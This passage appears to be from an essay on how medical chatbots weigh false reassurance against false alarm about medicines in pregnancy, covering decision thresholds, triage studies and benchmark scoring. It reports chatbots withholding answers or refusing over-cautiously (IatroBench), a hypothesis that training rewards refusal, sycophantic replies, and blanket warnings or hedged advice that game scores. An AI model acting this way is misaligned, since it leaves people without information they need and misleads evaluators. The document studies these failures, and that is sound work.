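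For each scenario, Gringras listed six to eight things that a good reply should contain and marked those likely to conflict with safety training, such as a schedule for reducing a sedative. On the marked items, replies to patients scored 68.9% and replies to doctors 82.0%. On the other items, the scores were 71.2% and 72.9%. If the models had written worse answers for patients overall, there should have been a similar gap on both kinds of item. But the comparison used only eight pairs of scenarios, and when Gringras treated each pair as one observation, the contrast between the two kinds of item could have been chance (p = 0.07).

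Gringras kept scenarios that had triggered excessive caution in at least four models during the pilots and didn't intend them to resemble everyday questions, so the results can't show how often patients meet this problem. The paired prompts differ in wording and type of request as well as in who is asking. At least one clinical detail changes in every pair, and 14 of the 22 pairs have different reference answers. A doctor's involvement implies supervision, which is sometimes a good reason for a chatbot to say more.

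Apart from one pair about access to medication abortion, the evidence concerns medicine in general. In pregnancy, withholding information could cause either false reassurance or false alarm. A woman who gets no clear answer about isotretinoin may finish the pack. I expect that women more often miss out on reassurance, as when a woman asks whether she can stay on sertraline and is told only to talk to a psychiatrist. The Arizona team introduced themselves as healthcare professionals, so if the same gap exists for pregnancy questions, patients would have received less complete answers than those the team recorded.

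### A reward that ignores harmful silence

Gringras suggests that training might cause this withholding. Developers shape a model partly by rewarding some replies and penalising others. If they penalise harmful statements heavily and harmful silence hardly at all, refusing becomes the safest policy for the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 1 point, a harmful statement loses 10 and a refusal scores 0. A model with an 85% chance of being right would average 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 points by answering, so refusing scores higher. This holds whenever the chance of a harmful statement is above 1 in 11, however badly the user needs the answer. If a refusal that harmed the user lost 2 points, answering would score higher in this case.

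Gringras compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because the law punishes them more for missing a test than for ordering one too many. In a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% said they practised it.

The results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it. Opus, for example, averaged 0.16 for harmful statements and 0.79 for harmful omissions, but the two scales differ and Gringras chose the scenarios to provoke omissions. Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would show a wider gap between patients and doctors, but found no support for this, with a correlation of 0.10. With only five models, the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be statistically significant, so the result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis properly would require training otherwise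 identical models with different rewards.

If the hypothesis is right, such a reward would favour false alarm in pregnancy as well as refusal. A grader who looks for harm from taking a drug may see nothing wrong with "avoid sertraline", just as a needless warning could get full marks on the Arizona safety scale. Other rewards may favour false reassurance. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which users rated agreeable replies as better and more trustworthy, so a developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings may reward it for giving in to them. The same chatbot could then be too cautious at first and too reassuring a few replies later.

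### When "ask your doctor" helps

Graders disagree about whether a referral counts as help. Of 551 replies in which the detailed protocol found a harmful omission, the primary judge scored 477 as having none. The judge's rubric caps the harm score at 1 if the reply offers a practical step that fits the user's circumstances, and a referral often meets that condition. Two physicians who used the same rubric also gave a harm score of zero to one of Opus's refusals to the alprazolam patient.

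They may have been partly right. Gringras acknowledges in the reference answer that ten days is too short for a safe reduction from that dose, and no guideline supports the schedule in that answer. A temporary prescription was probably the best solution, and the patient had not yet tried every way of getting one.

"Ask your doctor" is the right advice for a woman who has just had a positive pregnancy test while taking valproate, provided that the chatbot also tells her to keep taking her tablets and to call the same day. It doesn't help a healthy woman who is ten weeks pregnant and asks whether she can take acetaminophen for a headache. The main obstetric guidelines already cover her question, and referring her without an answer suggests a danger that they don't recognise.

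Advice to ask a doctor can do harm if a woman stops her medicine while she waits. Someone on sertraline who reads "ask your doctor before taking this" and can't get an appointment for three weeks may spend those weeks without treatment. A referral is also harmful if she has already said she can't reach that doctor. The IatroBench rubric scores such a reply 3 out of 4 for harm.

The urgency of a referral can matter more than the referral itself. The simulated Kenyan user with bleeding at 18 weeks suggested waiting until her Thursday appointment to tell her midwife. A chatbot that agreed would still have sent her to a health professional, but possibly days too late.

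## How the cost of each error sets the point at which to warn

A chatbot has to reply even when it is uncertain about a medicine, and the best reply depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do. Suppose the chatbot can only reassure the user or warn her against the medicine. Let p be the probability, given the information the chatbot has about her, that taking the medicine does more harm than avoiding it. Let R be the harm from false reassurance and A the harm from a false alarm, measured in the same unit.

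The probability p is not the chance of a birth defect. A drug known to cause one extra defect in 1,000 pregnancies can have a p close to zero if the illness it treats is far more dangerous.

The rule for when to warn takes four steps:

1. A warning is wrong if the drug does more good than harm, which has probability 1 − p. The expected cost of warning is therefore (1 − p)A.
2. Reassurance is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pR.
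3. Warning costs less when (1 − p)A < pR.
4. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + R), so the chatbot should warn when p is greater than A/(A + R).

Doubling both costs leaves this threshold unchanged, so only the cost ratio matters.

| Cost ratio (false reassurance : false alarm) | Warn when p is above |
|---|---|
| 10:1 | 0.09 |
| 5:1 | 0.17 |
| 1:1 | 0.50 |
| 1:5 | 0.83 |

The reasoning comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original version, in which Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before treating it is better than not treating it. We can also work backwards from a person's choices to how bad they consider each error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer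 as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 0.2.

### The same probability, opposite advice

Suppose a woman asks about an optional cold remedy with little pregnancy data, and the chatbot estimates a 20% probability (p) that it is harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented. False reassurance has a cost of 10, and a false alarm has a cost of 1 because going without the remedy would only mean a blocked nose for a few days. Warning her has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and reassuring her has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the chatbot should warn her.

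Now suppose she asks about an effective antiseizure drug. p is still 20% and false reassurance still costs 10, but a false alarm costs 50 because it could lead to a seizure. Warning her has an expected cost of 0.8 × 50 = 40, while reassuring her still has an expected cost of 2. The threshold for warning has risen from 0.09 to 0.83, which is above p, so the chatbot should reassure her.

If a developer chose a ratio of 10:1 for every medicine, the chatbot would give the right answer about the cold remedy but frighten the second woman into stopping her antiseizure drug.

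### Replies between "it's fine" and "stop"

Most real questions allow more than two replies. Suppose a woman who takes a long-term medicine for a serious illness has just had a positive pregnancy test. A chatbot could simply reassure her, or reassure her with conditions, such as a maximum dose or a week by which she must see her doctor. It could also tell her to keep taking the drug and call her prescriber today, or to stop now. The table gives invented costs for each reply, with the lowest expected cost at each value of p in bold.

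| Reply | Cost if she should come off the drug | Cost if she should stay on it | Expected cost, p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 30% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 100 | 0 | **1.0** | 5.0 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| Reassure with conditions | 40 | 1 | 1.4 | **3.0** | 12.7 | 38.1 |
| Keep taking it and call the prescriber today | 10 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | **6.5** | 9.8 |
| Stop now | 0 | 100 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | **5.0** |

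With these costs, plain reassurance is best only when p is below about 2%, calling the prescriber is best from about 12% to 90%, and "stop now" is best only above about 90%. False reassurance does most of its harm through weeks of further exposure, and a false alarm through sudden stopping. A phone call the same day prevents most of both harms, though it causes some worry and allows a little more exposure.

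That reply only works if the woman can reach someone by phone. If she can't reach anyone for three weeks, its costs might rise to 50 and 10, and reassurance with conditions would then be better at every value of p.

The costs also depend on the drug. Stopping valproate suddenly is dangerous even for a woman who should come off it. If "stop now" had a cost of 30 for her instead of 0, it would never be the best reply. Wrongly telling a woman to stop isotretinoin does so little harm that the cost might be 1 instead of 100, and "stop now" would then be the best reply whenever p is above about 1%.

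### When to ask for the gestational week

A question is worth asking if the answer could change the advice and the improvement outweighs the delay. Suppose an invented painkiller is harmless before 20 weeks of pregnancy and harmful afterwards, and 40% of the women who ask about it are past 20 weeks. False reassurance does 10 units of harm, and a false alarm does 2 because it leaves a woman in pain. Warning everyone does 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units of harm per woman on average, and reassuring everyone does 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the chatbot asks each woman how many weeks pregnant she is and always gets a correct answer, the only harm comes from asking, so it should ask as long as that harm is below 1.2.

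In a chat, the delay does almost no harm, but some women will leave without answering, and others will count from conception and give a figure two weeks too low. The chatbot can reduce both problems by stating the rule along with the question: "Don't take it after 20 weeks. How many weeks is it since your last period began?"

If the answer to a question would not change the advice, the chatbot should give the advice before asking. For example, a woman taking isotretinoin must stop at any stage of pregnancy, and how far along she is matters only for estimating the harm the drug may already have done.

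Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 model with two thresholds. The doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, tests if it is between the two, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one.

Models seem to be poor at recognising when they should ask for more information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) includes 37 decisions for which the right response was to seek clarification. Four of the five models recognised between 3 and 10 of them, and the fifth recognised none. When the researchers asked one model whether it had enough information, it correctly flagged 36 of the 37, but it also flagged over half of the 98 cases where it had enough. Asking too often is also a problem, because users who have to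 answer needless questions may give up.

### Recovering a model's cost ratio from its decisions

A chatbot that gives advice implicitly weights false reassurance against false alarm, even if nobody chose the weights. The best evidence on these weights comes from emergency triage, where a missed emergency corresponds to false reassurance and an unnecessary hospital visit to a false alarm.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The service sent only 31 of 64 emergencies (48%) to an emergency department and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in the other 33. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 cases that patients could have managed at home.

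Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked whether a language model fails to recognise emergencies, or recognises them but requires too much certainty before sending anyone to hospital. They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, using the same cases. For each case, they asked the model how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. They then found the single probability threshold that best reproduced the model's decisions and converted it into a cost ratio. For example, a model that refers patients whenever its estimate is above 1 in 11 behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

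The models ranked the cases very well. On the main set of 576, they gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Without being given a ratio, the models from other families in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies. They sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to hospital, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health.

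They conclude that an unstated preference against sending people to hospital caused much of ChatGPT Health's failure. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because at the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed. The service may not have applied any consistent threshold. They also couldn't test the service itself, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't published its instructions. All 64 emergencies were versions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). On a larger set of 1,248 cases, which counted borderline cases as emergencies, the ranking was somewhat worse, at 88% to 94% for the main models.

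Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, raise a different doubt, which is that the format of a test can affect how many emergencies models appear to miss. They gave six leading models the four cases behind the 48% figure, and the models missed 17% of the emergencies in the original multiple-choice format. The team also had an AI model rewrite the cases in words a patient might use, and a clinician checked the results. The six models missed 50% of the emergencies when they replied freely to these messages, and 21% when they had to answer with a single letter. All the free-text replies counted as misses advised seeing a doctor soon, often the same day. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text replies were conditional, such as advice to go to hospital if a glucose reading was high, and graders had to turn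 these into a single level of urgency. Yamin and colleagues' yes-or-no question also leaves no room for conditional replies, although they may be the best ones.

### How far a stated ratio changes the advice

When the models were not told how to weigh the two errors, their recovered ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies. The ratios also changed with the reasoning setting of the same model. They can be misleading on their own because they depend on the model's probability estimates, which were poor for most of the models. For example, a model that refers patients only when it puts the probability of an emergency above 10% has a cautious recovered ratio of 9:1, but it will still miss a real emergency if it puts the probability at 5%.

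Yamin and colleagues then gave the models seven ratios in turn, from 1:100 to 100:1, and worked out the ratio each model followed. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the instructions closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their behaviour when the stated ratio changed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will follow a ratio written into its instructions.

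The alternative is to keep the decision outside the model. Clinicians review a sample of cases and choose a ratio for weighing the two kinds of error, and a program finds the probability threshold that minimizes the weighted total of errors on that sample. The program then applies this threshold to the model's estimates for new patients. This works even if the estimates are all too high or too low, provided riskier cases still get higher ones.

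Small models have more trouble with the arithmetic. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six of them decisions with stated costs, in medicine and other fields. When the models were asked for a direct answer, a quarter to a half of each model's decisions were inconsistent with the probability it had just given. When prompts could omit one or both costs, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training on worked examples raised this to 85% or more.

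### Fewer misses, more false alarms

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found a very different balance of errors from the one in ChatGPT Health. They tested the chatbots on 112 cases, each with four possible levels of urgency. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 763 of their 786 errors were overly urgent recommendations.

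Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more (Spearman correlation −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). They ranked the cases in a similar order but used different cutoffs between levels of urgency. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the share of emergencies caught did not fall, so some of the excess caution had not been needed to catch emergencies.

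The trade-off between false reassurance and false alarm applies when a chatbot's ability to tell which cases need a warning stays the same. Better knowledge can reduce both errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three chatbots answered questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its replies and too much in 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 recommended too little in 13.3% and too much in 7.3%.

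### What carries over to medicines in pregnancy

The formula and the method of asking separately for a probability and a decision both apply to any choice between two errors. The method could help explain the Korean test, in which GPT-4o mini called 98 of 100 drugs contraindicated. If the model gave higher probabilities of harm to the drugs on the official list than to the others, a higher threshold for warning would remove many of its false alarms. If it gave all 100 drugs much the same probability, only better information would help, such as the entries the researchers retrieved for it.

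None of these triage studies concerned medicines in pregnancy, so we don't know what cost ratios chatbots apply to them or how well they would follow a stated one. An unnecessary trip to hospital is seldom dangerous, so a ratio of 10:1 is reasonable for most patients in triage. But avoiding a medicine can be very dangerous, and the right ratio may be 10:1 for a cold remedy and 1:5 for an antiseizure drug. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system with no stated priorities ask for them or use a "safety-prioritized default". For a pregnant woman on an antiseizure drug, it isn't obvious whether the safer default is to warn her or to reassure her.

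The probability is also harder to estimate than in triage. Specialists disagree about the evidence for many medicines in pregnancy, and the chatbot has to combine that uncertainty with facts about the woman that it may not have. Triage isn't always clear-cut either, and physicians in the ChatGPT Health test accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency for half of the cases. Asking a model how confident it is may not help much. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of replies, including all 23 missed emergencies.

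### Who should set the ratio

The woman has the strongest claim, because she lives with her illness and will usually raise the child. Researchers can estimate her preferences with a choice experiment, in which people choose between imaginary drugs with different benefits and risks. In *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018) ran one with 103 women with epilepsy who could become pregnant, and found the same 5:1 trade-off between seizure control and fetal risk that Mbizvo and colleagues cite.

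In clinical trials, valproate had ranked first for generalised or unclassified epilepsy, followed by topiramate and then lamotrigine. Weighting the results by the women's preferences reversed the order. The chance of remission was 7 points higher with valproate than with topiramate. The women would have accepted about 1.4 points of added fetal risk for that benefit, but the actual increase was about 6.7 points.

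This 5:1 ratio compares a point of fetal risk with a point of seizure control, so a chatbot can't use it directly to weigh false reassurance against false alarm. It is also an average for women choosing a drug in advance, who might weigh the two differently if they were already pregnant and afraid of a seizure. Priorities also differ between groups. In *Patient Preference for Antiepileptic Drugs Treatment in China*, a study that included men, patients gave most weight to how well the drug worked, then to effects on the fetus.

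Clinicians know more about the outcomes and have seen both errors. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, fetal safety accounted for 71% of the importance doctors gave to a medicine's features. That figure depends on which features the researchers included, so it can't be compared with the women's 5:1. Still, a doctor who would feel responsible for a malformation may well weigh it more heavily than the patient does.

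Regulators are publicly accountable and can set limits that protect the future child, as the European rules on valproate do. But they decide for whole groups of patients and can't take account of one woman's history of seizures. Developers set the relative weight of false reassurance and false alarm whenever nobody else does, but they have the weakest claim to do so, because they hear more about false reassurance and may want to avoid lawsuits.

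I think developers should publish a default warning threshold for each type of medicine, based on clinical advice and studies of patients' preferences, and within the regulator's limits. The user should then be able to adjust it without having to name a number. *The development of a patient decision aid to reduce decisional conflict* describes a website that asks women deciding about antidepressants in pregnancy how much each issue matters to them. A chatbot could ask similar questions, at least when the decision isn't urgent.

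A user may say she isn't worried about the baby because she wants permission to take a medicine. Her answer can change how the chatbot weighs false reassurance against false alarm, but it must not change the chatbot's estimate of the risk, and the chatbot should still tell her what that risk is.

### Whether harm to the woman and the fetus can share a scale

The rule works only if the harm from each error is measured in the same unit. Many people will object that no number of relapses in a mother can equal a malformation in her child. The harms fall on different people, one of whom can't be asked, and people disagree about the moral status of a fetus.

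Health economists have worked for decades on how to weigh outcomes for the woman and the fetus without agreeing on a method. *How are maternal and fetal outcomes incorporated when measuring benefits of interventions* (Abel, Dakin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 127 studies of treatments in pregnancy that measured benefit in years of healthy life. Of these, 59 counted only the fetus, 13 counted only the woman and 49 counted both, usually by adding the two together. One study gave mother and child a joint score: 1 if both were healthy, 0.6 if the child had a permanent nerve injury, and 0.03 if the mother died and the child was healthy. It took these values from expert opinion and didn't justify them.

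These disagreements are a good reason to distrust any single number. But a chatbot's advice to stop or continue a drug always implies some view of how the harms to the woman and the fetus compare, even if the chatbot doesn't state one. An evaluation that counts only harm to the fetus gives the woman's health no weight. The harms also overlap, since uncontrolled seizures can hurt both the woman and the fetus.

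People can make such comparisons when asked. Adesanya, Anderejevic and colleagues, in *Abstracts from the 8th International Conference for Healthcare and Medical Students (ICHAMS)*, asked 32 pregnant women and 32 relatives to consider combinations of a blood clot in the mother and different outcomes for the fetus. They used the standard gamble, which measures how bad an outcome is by the risk of something worse that a person would accept to avoid that outcome.

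The best advice often doesn't depend on the exact weight given to each harm. In the four-reply table, the harms from wrongly staying on the drug fall mainly on the child, and those from wrongly stopping it fall first on the woman. At a p of 30%, "keep taking it and call the prescriber today" remains the best reply whether we count the harms from wrongly staying on the drug at a third of their listed values or at 20 times those values. People who disagree strongly about what a fetus is owed could therefore still agree on that advice. They would be less likely to agree about which epilepsy drug a woman should choose before she conceives, but she then has time to discuss it with her doctor.

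## How to score an evaluation by the direction of error

Suppose an evaluator asks three chatbots about 100 medicines. In the user's situation, the right advice is to avoid 20 of them and take the other 80. Bot A answers "avoid" every time. Bot B wrongly reassures the user about 4 medicines and wrongly warns her about another 4. Bot C never wrongly reassures her but raises 12 false alarms.

| | Bot A | Bot B | Bot C |
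|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurances (of 20) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 80) | 80 | 4 | 12 |
| Accuracy | 20% | 92% | 88% |
| Cost at a ratio of 10:1 | 80 | 44 | 12 |
| Cost if ten of A's and C's false alarms weigh 10 each | 170 | 44 | 102 |

B has the highest accuracy because accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. If one false reassurance is as bad as ten false alarms, C is much better than B. If a false reassurance is given r times the weight of a false alarm, B's weighted errors total 4r + 4 and C's total 12, so C is better whenever r is above 2. When r is above 19, even A is better than B.

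The last row shows the problem with using one ratio for every drug. Suppose ten of C's false alarms concern essential treatments, such as antiseizure drugs, and each weighs 10 instead of 1. C's weighted error total is then 10 × 10 + 2 = 102. B's total is still 44 if its own false alarms are about minor remedies, so the single ratio ranked the two in the wrong order. Each question needs its own weights, for the same reason that the threshold for warning differs between a cold remedy and an antiseizure drug.

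The result also depends on how many of the questions are about medicines to avoid. In this test, "avoid" is right for 20% of the medicines, but the Norwegian advisers recommended avoiding the medicine in only 3% of their answers. B misses 20% of the drugs to avoid and raises a false alarm about 5% of the others, while C misses none and raises a false alarm about 15%. If 1,000 women ask and 30 of them should avoid the drug, B gives 6 false reassurances and about 49 false alarms, for a weighted error total of about 109 with the flat 10:1 ratio. C gives about 146 false alarms, for a total of about 146. With the same error rates as before, B now ranks ahead of C.

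*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of how well models find errors in medical physics calculations, includes a formula for the share of alarms that are real. Let π be the share of drugs that should be avoided, s the share of those drugs that the chatbot warns about, and f its false alarm rate on the rest. The share of warnings that are right is then πs/[πs + (1 − π)f]. In the invented test, 63% of C's warnings are right, but only about 17% would be with the Norwegian mix.

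### What WHBench penalises

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 women's health scenarios, three times each. (Gruber and colleagues have a different benchmark with a similar name.) Clinicians wrote the reference answers, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies on 23 criteria. A reply gains 6 points if it contains no unsafe statement and loses 5 if it contains one. It gains 5 points if it has no unsafe omission and loses 4 if it has one.

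Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 72.1%. The share of replies with an unsafe statement or omission ranged from 12.8% for Opus to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This share could differ greatly between models with similar averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%, but 27.0% of Sonnet's replies were unsafe, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's.

The safety penalties are milder than they look, because 150 points separate the worst possible reply from the best. A reply that makes an unsafe statement but meets every other criterion loses 11 points and scores 92.7%. If it also reached the wrong main conclusion and overlooked a contraindication, it would still score 82.7%, and WHBench labels any reply above 80% "correct". A dangerous reply will often fail several more criteria, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

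*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a separate flag for critical safety errors, so good marks elsewhere can't cancel them. For medicines in pregnancy, the flag should cover both "valproate is harmless" and "stop your valproate tonight".

WHBench has only six scenarios about pregnancy, and its published harm rate combines unsafe statements with unsafe omissions. Its instructions also prohibited clarifying questions, so it can't test whether a model would ask how many weeks pregnant the user is.

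### NOHARM and the cost of doing nothing

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark of 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Three physicians rated each possible action in a case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 to 9. A model should recommend actions rated 7 or more and not those rated 3 or less. Leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 is a severe error of commission.

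In the newest version, from 2026, the main comparison covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This share may be somewhat too high, because the AI grader often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it.

The team also scored an imaginary adviser who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. This comparator tests the idea that a chatbot is safe when it stays silent. In pregnancy, though, doing nothing means that a woman who already takes a drug continues it, while one who has not started goes without. A test of chatbot advice on medicines in pregnancy therefore needs two comparators, one that always advises taking the drug and one that always advises avoiding it. NOHARM covers ten specialties,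 but not obstetrics.

Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. They chose these weights because small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. That stability is sensible for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

### Expected cost, and three different winners

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) rates models by their expected deployment cost, which is the total penalty for a model's mistakes divided by the number of patients. It uses 200 invented patients with fevers, based on data from Nigerian primary health centres. For each patient, a model must choose between treatment at the centre, same-day referral and immediate referral. In the "balanced" set of penalties, the penalty is 20 for keeping an emergency at the centre, 8 for giving it the less urgent referral and 3 for referring a mild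 case immediately.

Each of the three sets of penalties produced a different winner. When the penalty was very high for a missed emergency and low for a referral, a rule that refers everyone immediately had an average penalty of 0.70 per patient. That was lower than for any of the three models, the best of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.91. The rule, which is Bot A's strategy, did well partly because half of the invented patients were emergencies.

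Under the balanced list of weights, the paper reports a weighted total of 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't match the paper's own weights and error counts, which give between 0.91 and 1.00 for Llama and between 0.71 and 0.90 for Claude, reversing their order. Readers can only catch a problem like this if the evaluator publishes the counts as well as the weighted total.

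IyawoBench also shows why a test should grade urgency. Llama 3.1 8B referred every emergency from the health centre, so it scored 100% on an earlier measure of safety. But it chose the less urgent type of referral for 77 of the 100 emergencies. A test of pregnancy medicines would have the same flaw if "mention it at your next appointment" counted as an acceptable answer for a newly pregnant woman on valproate.

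### Where the weights come from

Other medical benchmarks use quite different weights. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) counts a missed handover to a human as five times as bad as an unnecessary one, and uses 10:1 as a check. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) counts missed problems and false warnings equally, but suggests that a system in real use might need to give misses more weight. *ClinicalBench* (2026) instead counts reporting a condition the patient doesn't have as twice as bad as other errors, and leaves testing that choice for later.

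None of these weights is based on measured harm. Even for a single disease, the right weight can be very uncertain. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) rates missing a case of syphilis as 10 to 100 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, and uses 30 as an illustration.

Evaluators can still limit the effect of a poorly guessed ratio. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* set its main ratio before scoring and later recalculated the results for ratios from 1:1 to 20:1. Setting the ratio in advance prevents developers from picking one that favours their own model, and recalculating the results shows whether the ranking depends on the ratio chosen.

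### Omission is not false reassurance

Omissions can cause false alarm as well as false reassurance, so the finding that most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions doesn't show that chatbots mainly give false reassurance.

Suppose a woman who is 24 weeks pregnant asks about her preventer inhaler for asthma and about ibuprofen for her back. A reply that doesn't tell her to avoid the ibuprofen gives false reassurance, while one that urges caution about medicines in general but doesn't tell her to keep using the inhaler raises a false alarm. NOHARM's scoring would count one omission in each case.

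Gringras scored harmful statements and harmful omissions separately in IatroBench, but this split has the same limit. The simplest solution is for rubric writers to give each item a second tag that records whether a user who acted on the error would take too much of a medicine or too little. Graders could then count errors of commission and omission within each direction.

Some harm categories mix the two directions of error even more, so a chatbot could switch from one to the other without changing its score. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) separates "harm" from "overburden", which is unnecessary escalation of care, but its "harm" covers both care that a model wrongly recommends and care that it wrongly withholds. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, put causing anxiety and giving false reassurance into one category, "psychological harm".

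### How blanket warnings win

A chatbot that warns everyone can look safe and score well on some popular metrics. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent behaved unsafely, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five real models scored. In general, this policy scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe items. Llama 3.1 8B got its 0.67 in the Korean test this way.

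*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters, the programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and replies, on prescriptions paired with patient profiles and found similar behaviour. Llama-Guard-2 caught 97.4% of the unsafe prescriptions but also flagged 80.3% of the safe ones. Its predecessor caught 0.3% of the unsafe ones and flagged none of the safe ones. Their accuracies, 60.1% and 48.1%, don't show that they failed in opposite ways. These failures are unsurprising because the filters were built to detect harmful content, but a company that reused one to check medicines would get either constant warnings or almost none.

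Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) guards well against blanket warnings. The company, which makes clinical software, tested 20 models on 900 synthetic patients. For each patient, a model could flag a dangerous condition or leave the patient to routine care. The scale gives 100 points for perfect answers and 0 for flagging the same condition in every patient. Missing a serious case carries a penalty of 7, while flagging a benign case or naming the wrong danger carries a penalty of 1.

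Requiring models to name the right danger matters a great deal. A policy that flagged everyone but named the right danger each time would score 42.7, higher than five of the 20 models. An evaluation of answers about medicines in pregnancy could likewise give only partial credit to a reply that warns against ibuprofen at 24 weeks because of "birth defects" and never mentions the fetal kidneys.

A chatbot can also get an undeservedly high score on a rubric by giving conflicting advice in one reply. "Many women take this safely, but it may harm the baby, so avoid it unless your doctor agrees" contains a phrase that meets nearly every criterion. Graders should first decide what a reader would probably do after reading the reply: keep taking the medicine, stop, or call someone today. They can then compare that action with the reference answer.

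### Pairs of questions

Writing questions in pairs is the strongest protection against both blanket warnings and blanket reassurance. Both questions in a pair concern the same drug, but one detail differs, so that caution is right in one and wrong in the other. A chatbot gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Bot A would answer half of the individual questions correctly but get no credit.

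| Detail that changes | Caution is right | Alarm is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Week and duration | Daily ibuprofen for back pain at 24 weeks | One ibuprofen tablet already taken at 22 weeks |
| Purpose | Misoprostol for stomach protection, in a pregnancy the woman wants to continue | Misoprostol to complete a miscarriage |
| Illness | A statin for high cholesterol in a healthy woman of 30 | A statin that a cardiologist has continued after a heart attack |
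| Reason for taking it | Acetaminophen every day for two weeks for a new headache at 30 weeks | Acetaminophen for a fever of 39 °C at 8 weeks |

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested diagnosis in mothers and children with 217 pairs of cases written by experts. Accuracy on the first case of each pair overstated how reliable the models were by 16 to 28 percentage points. MedGuardBench applies a similar idea to medicines. For every drug, it includes patients for whom the drug is safe and others for whom it is unsafe, and about half of the safe cases look risky at first sight. But pregnancy and breastfeeding are only one of its 17 risk categories, so it can't replace a dedicated test.

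The test also has to be large enough. Bot C made no false reassurances on the 20 questions where it could have made one, but its true rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot falsely reassures users on fewer than 1 in 100 such questions, an evaluator needs about 300 of them with no false reassurances. Repeating questions about a few famous teratogens to reach that number would not help much, because a model may answer accurately about isotretinoin but poorly about rarer drugs.

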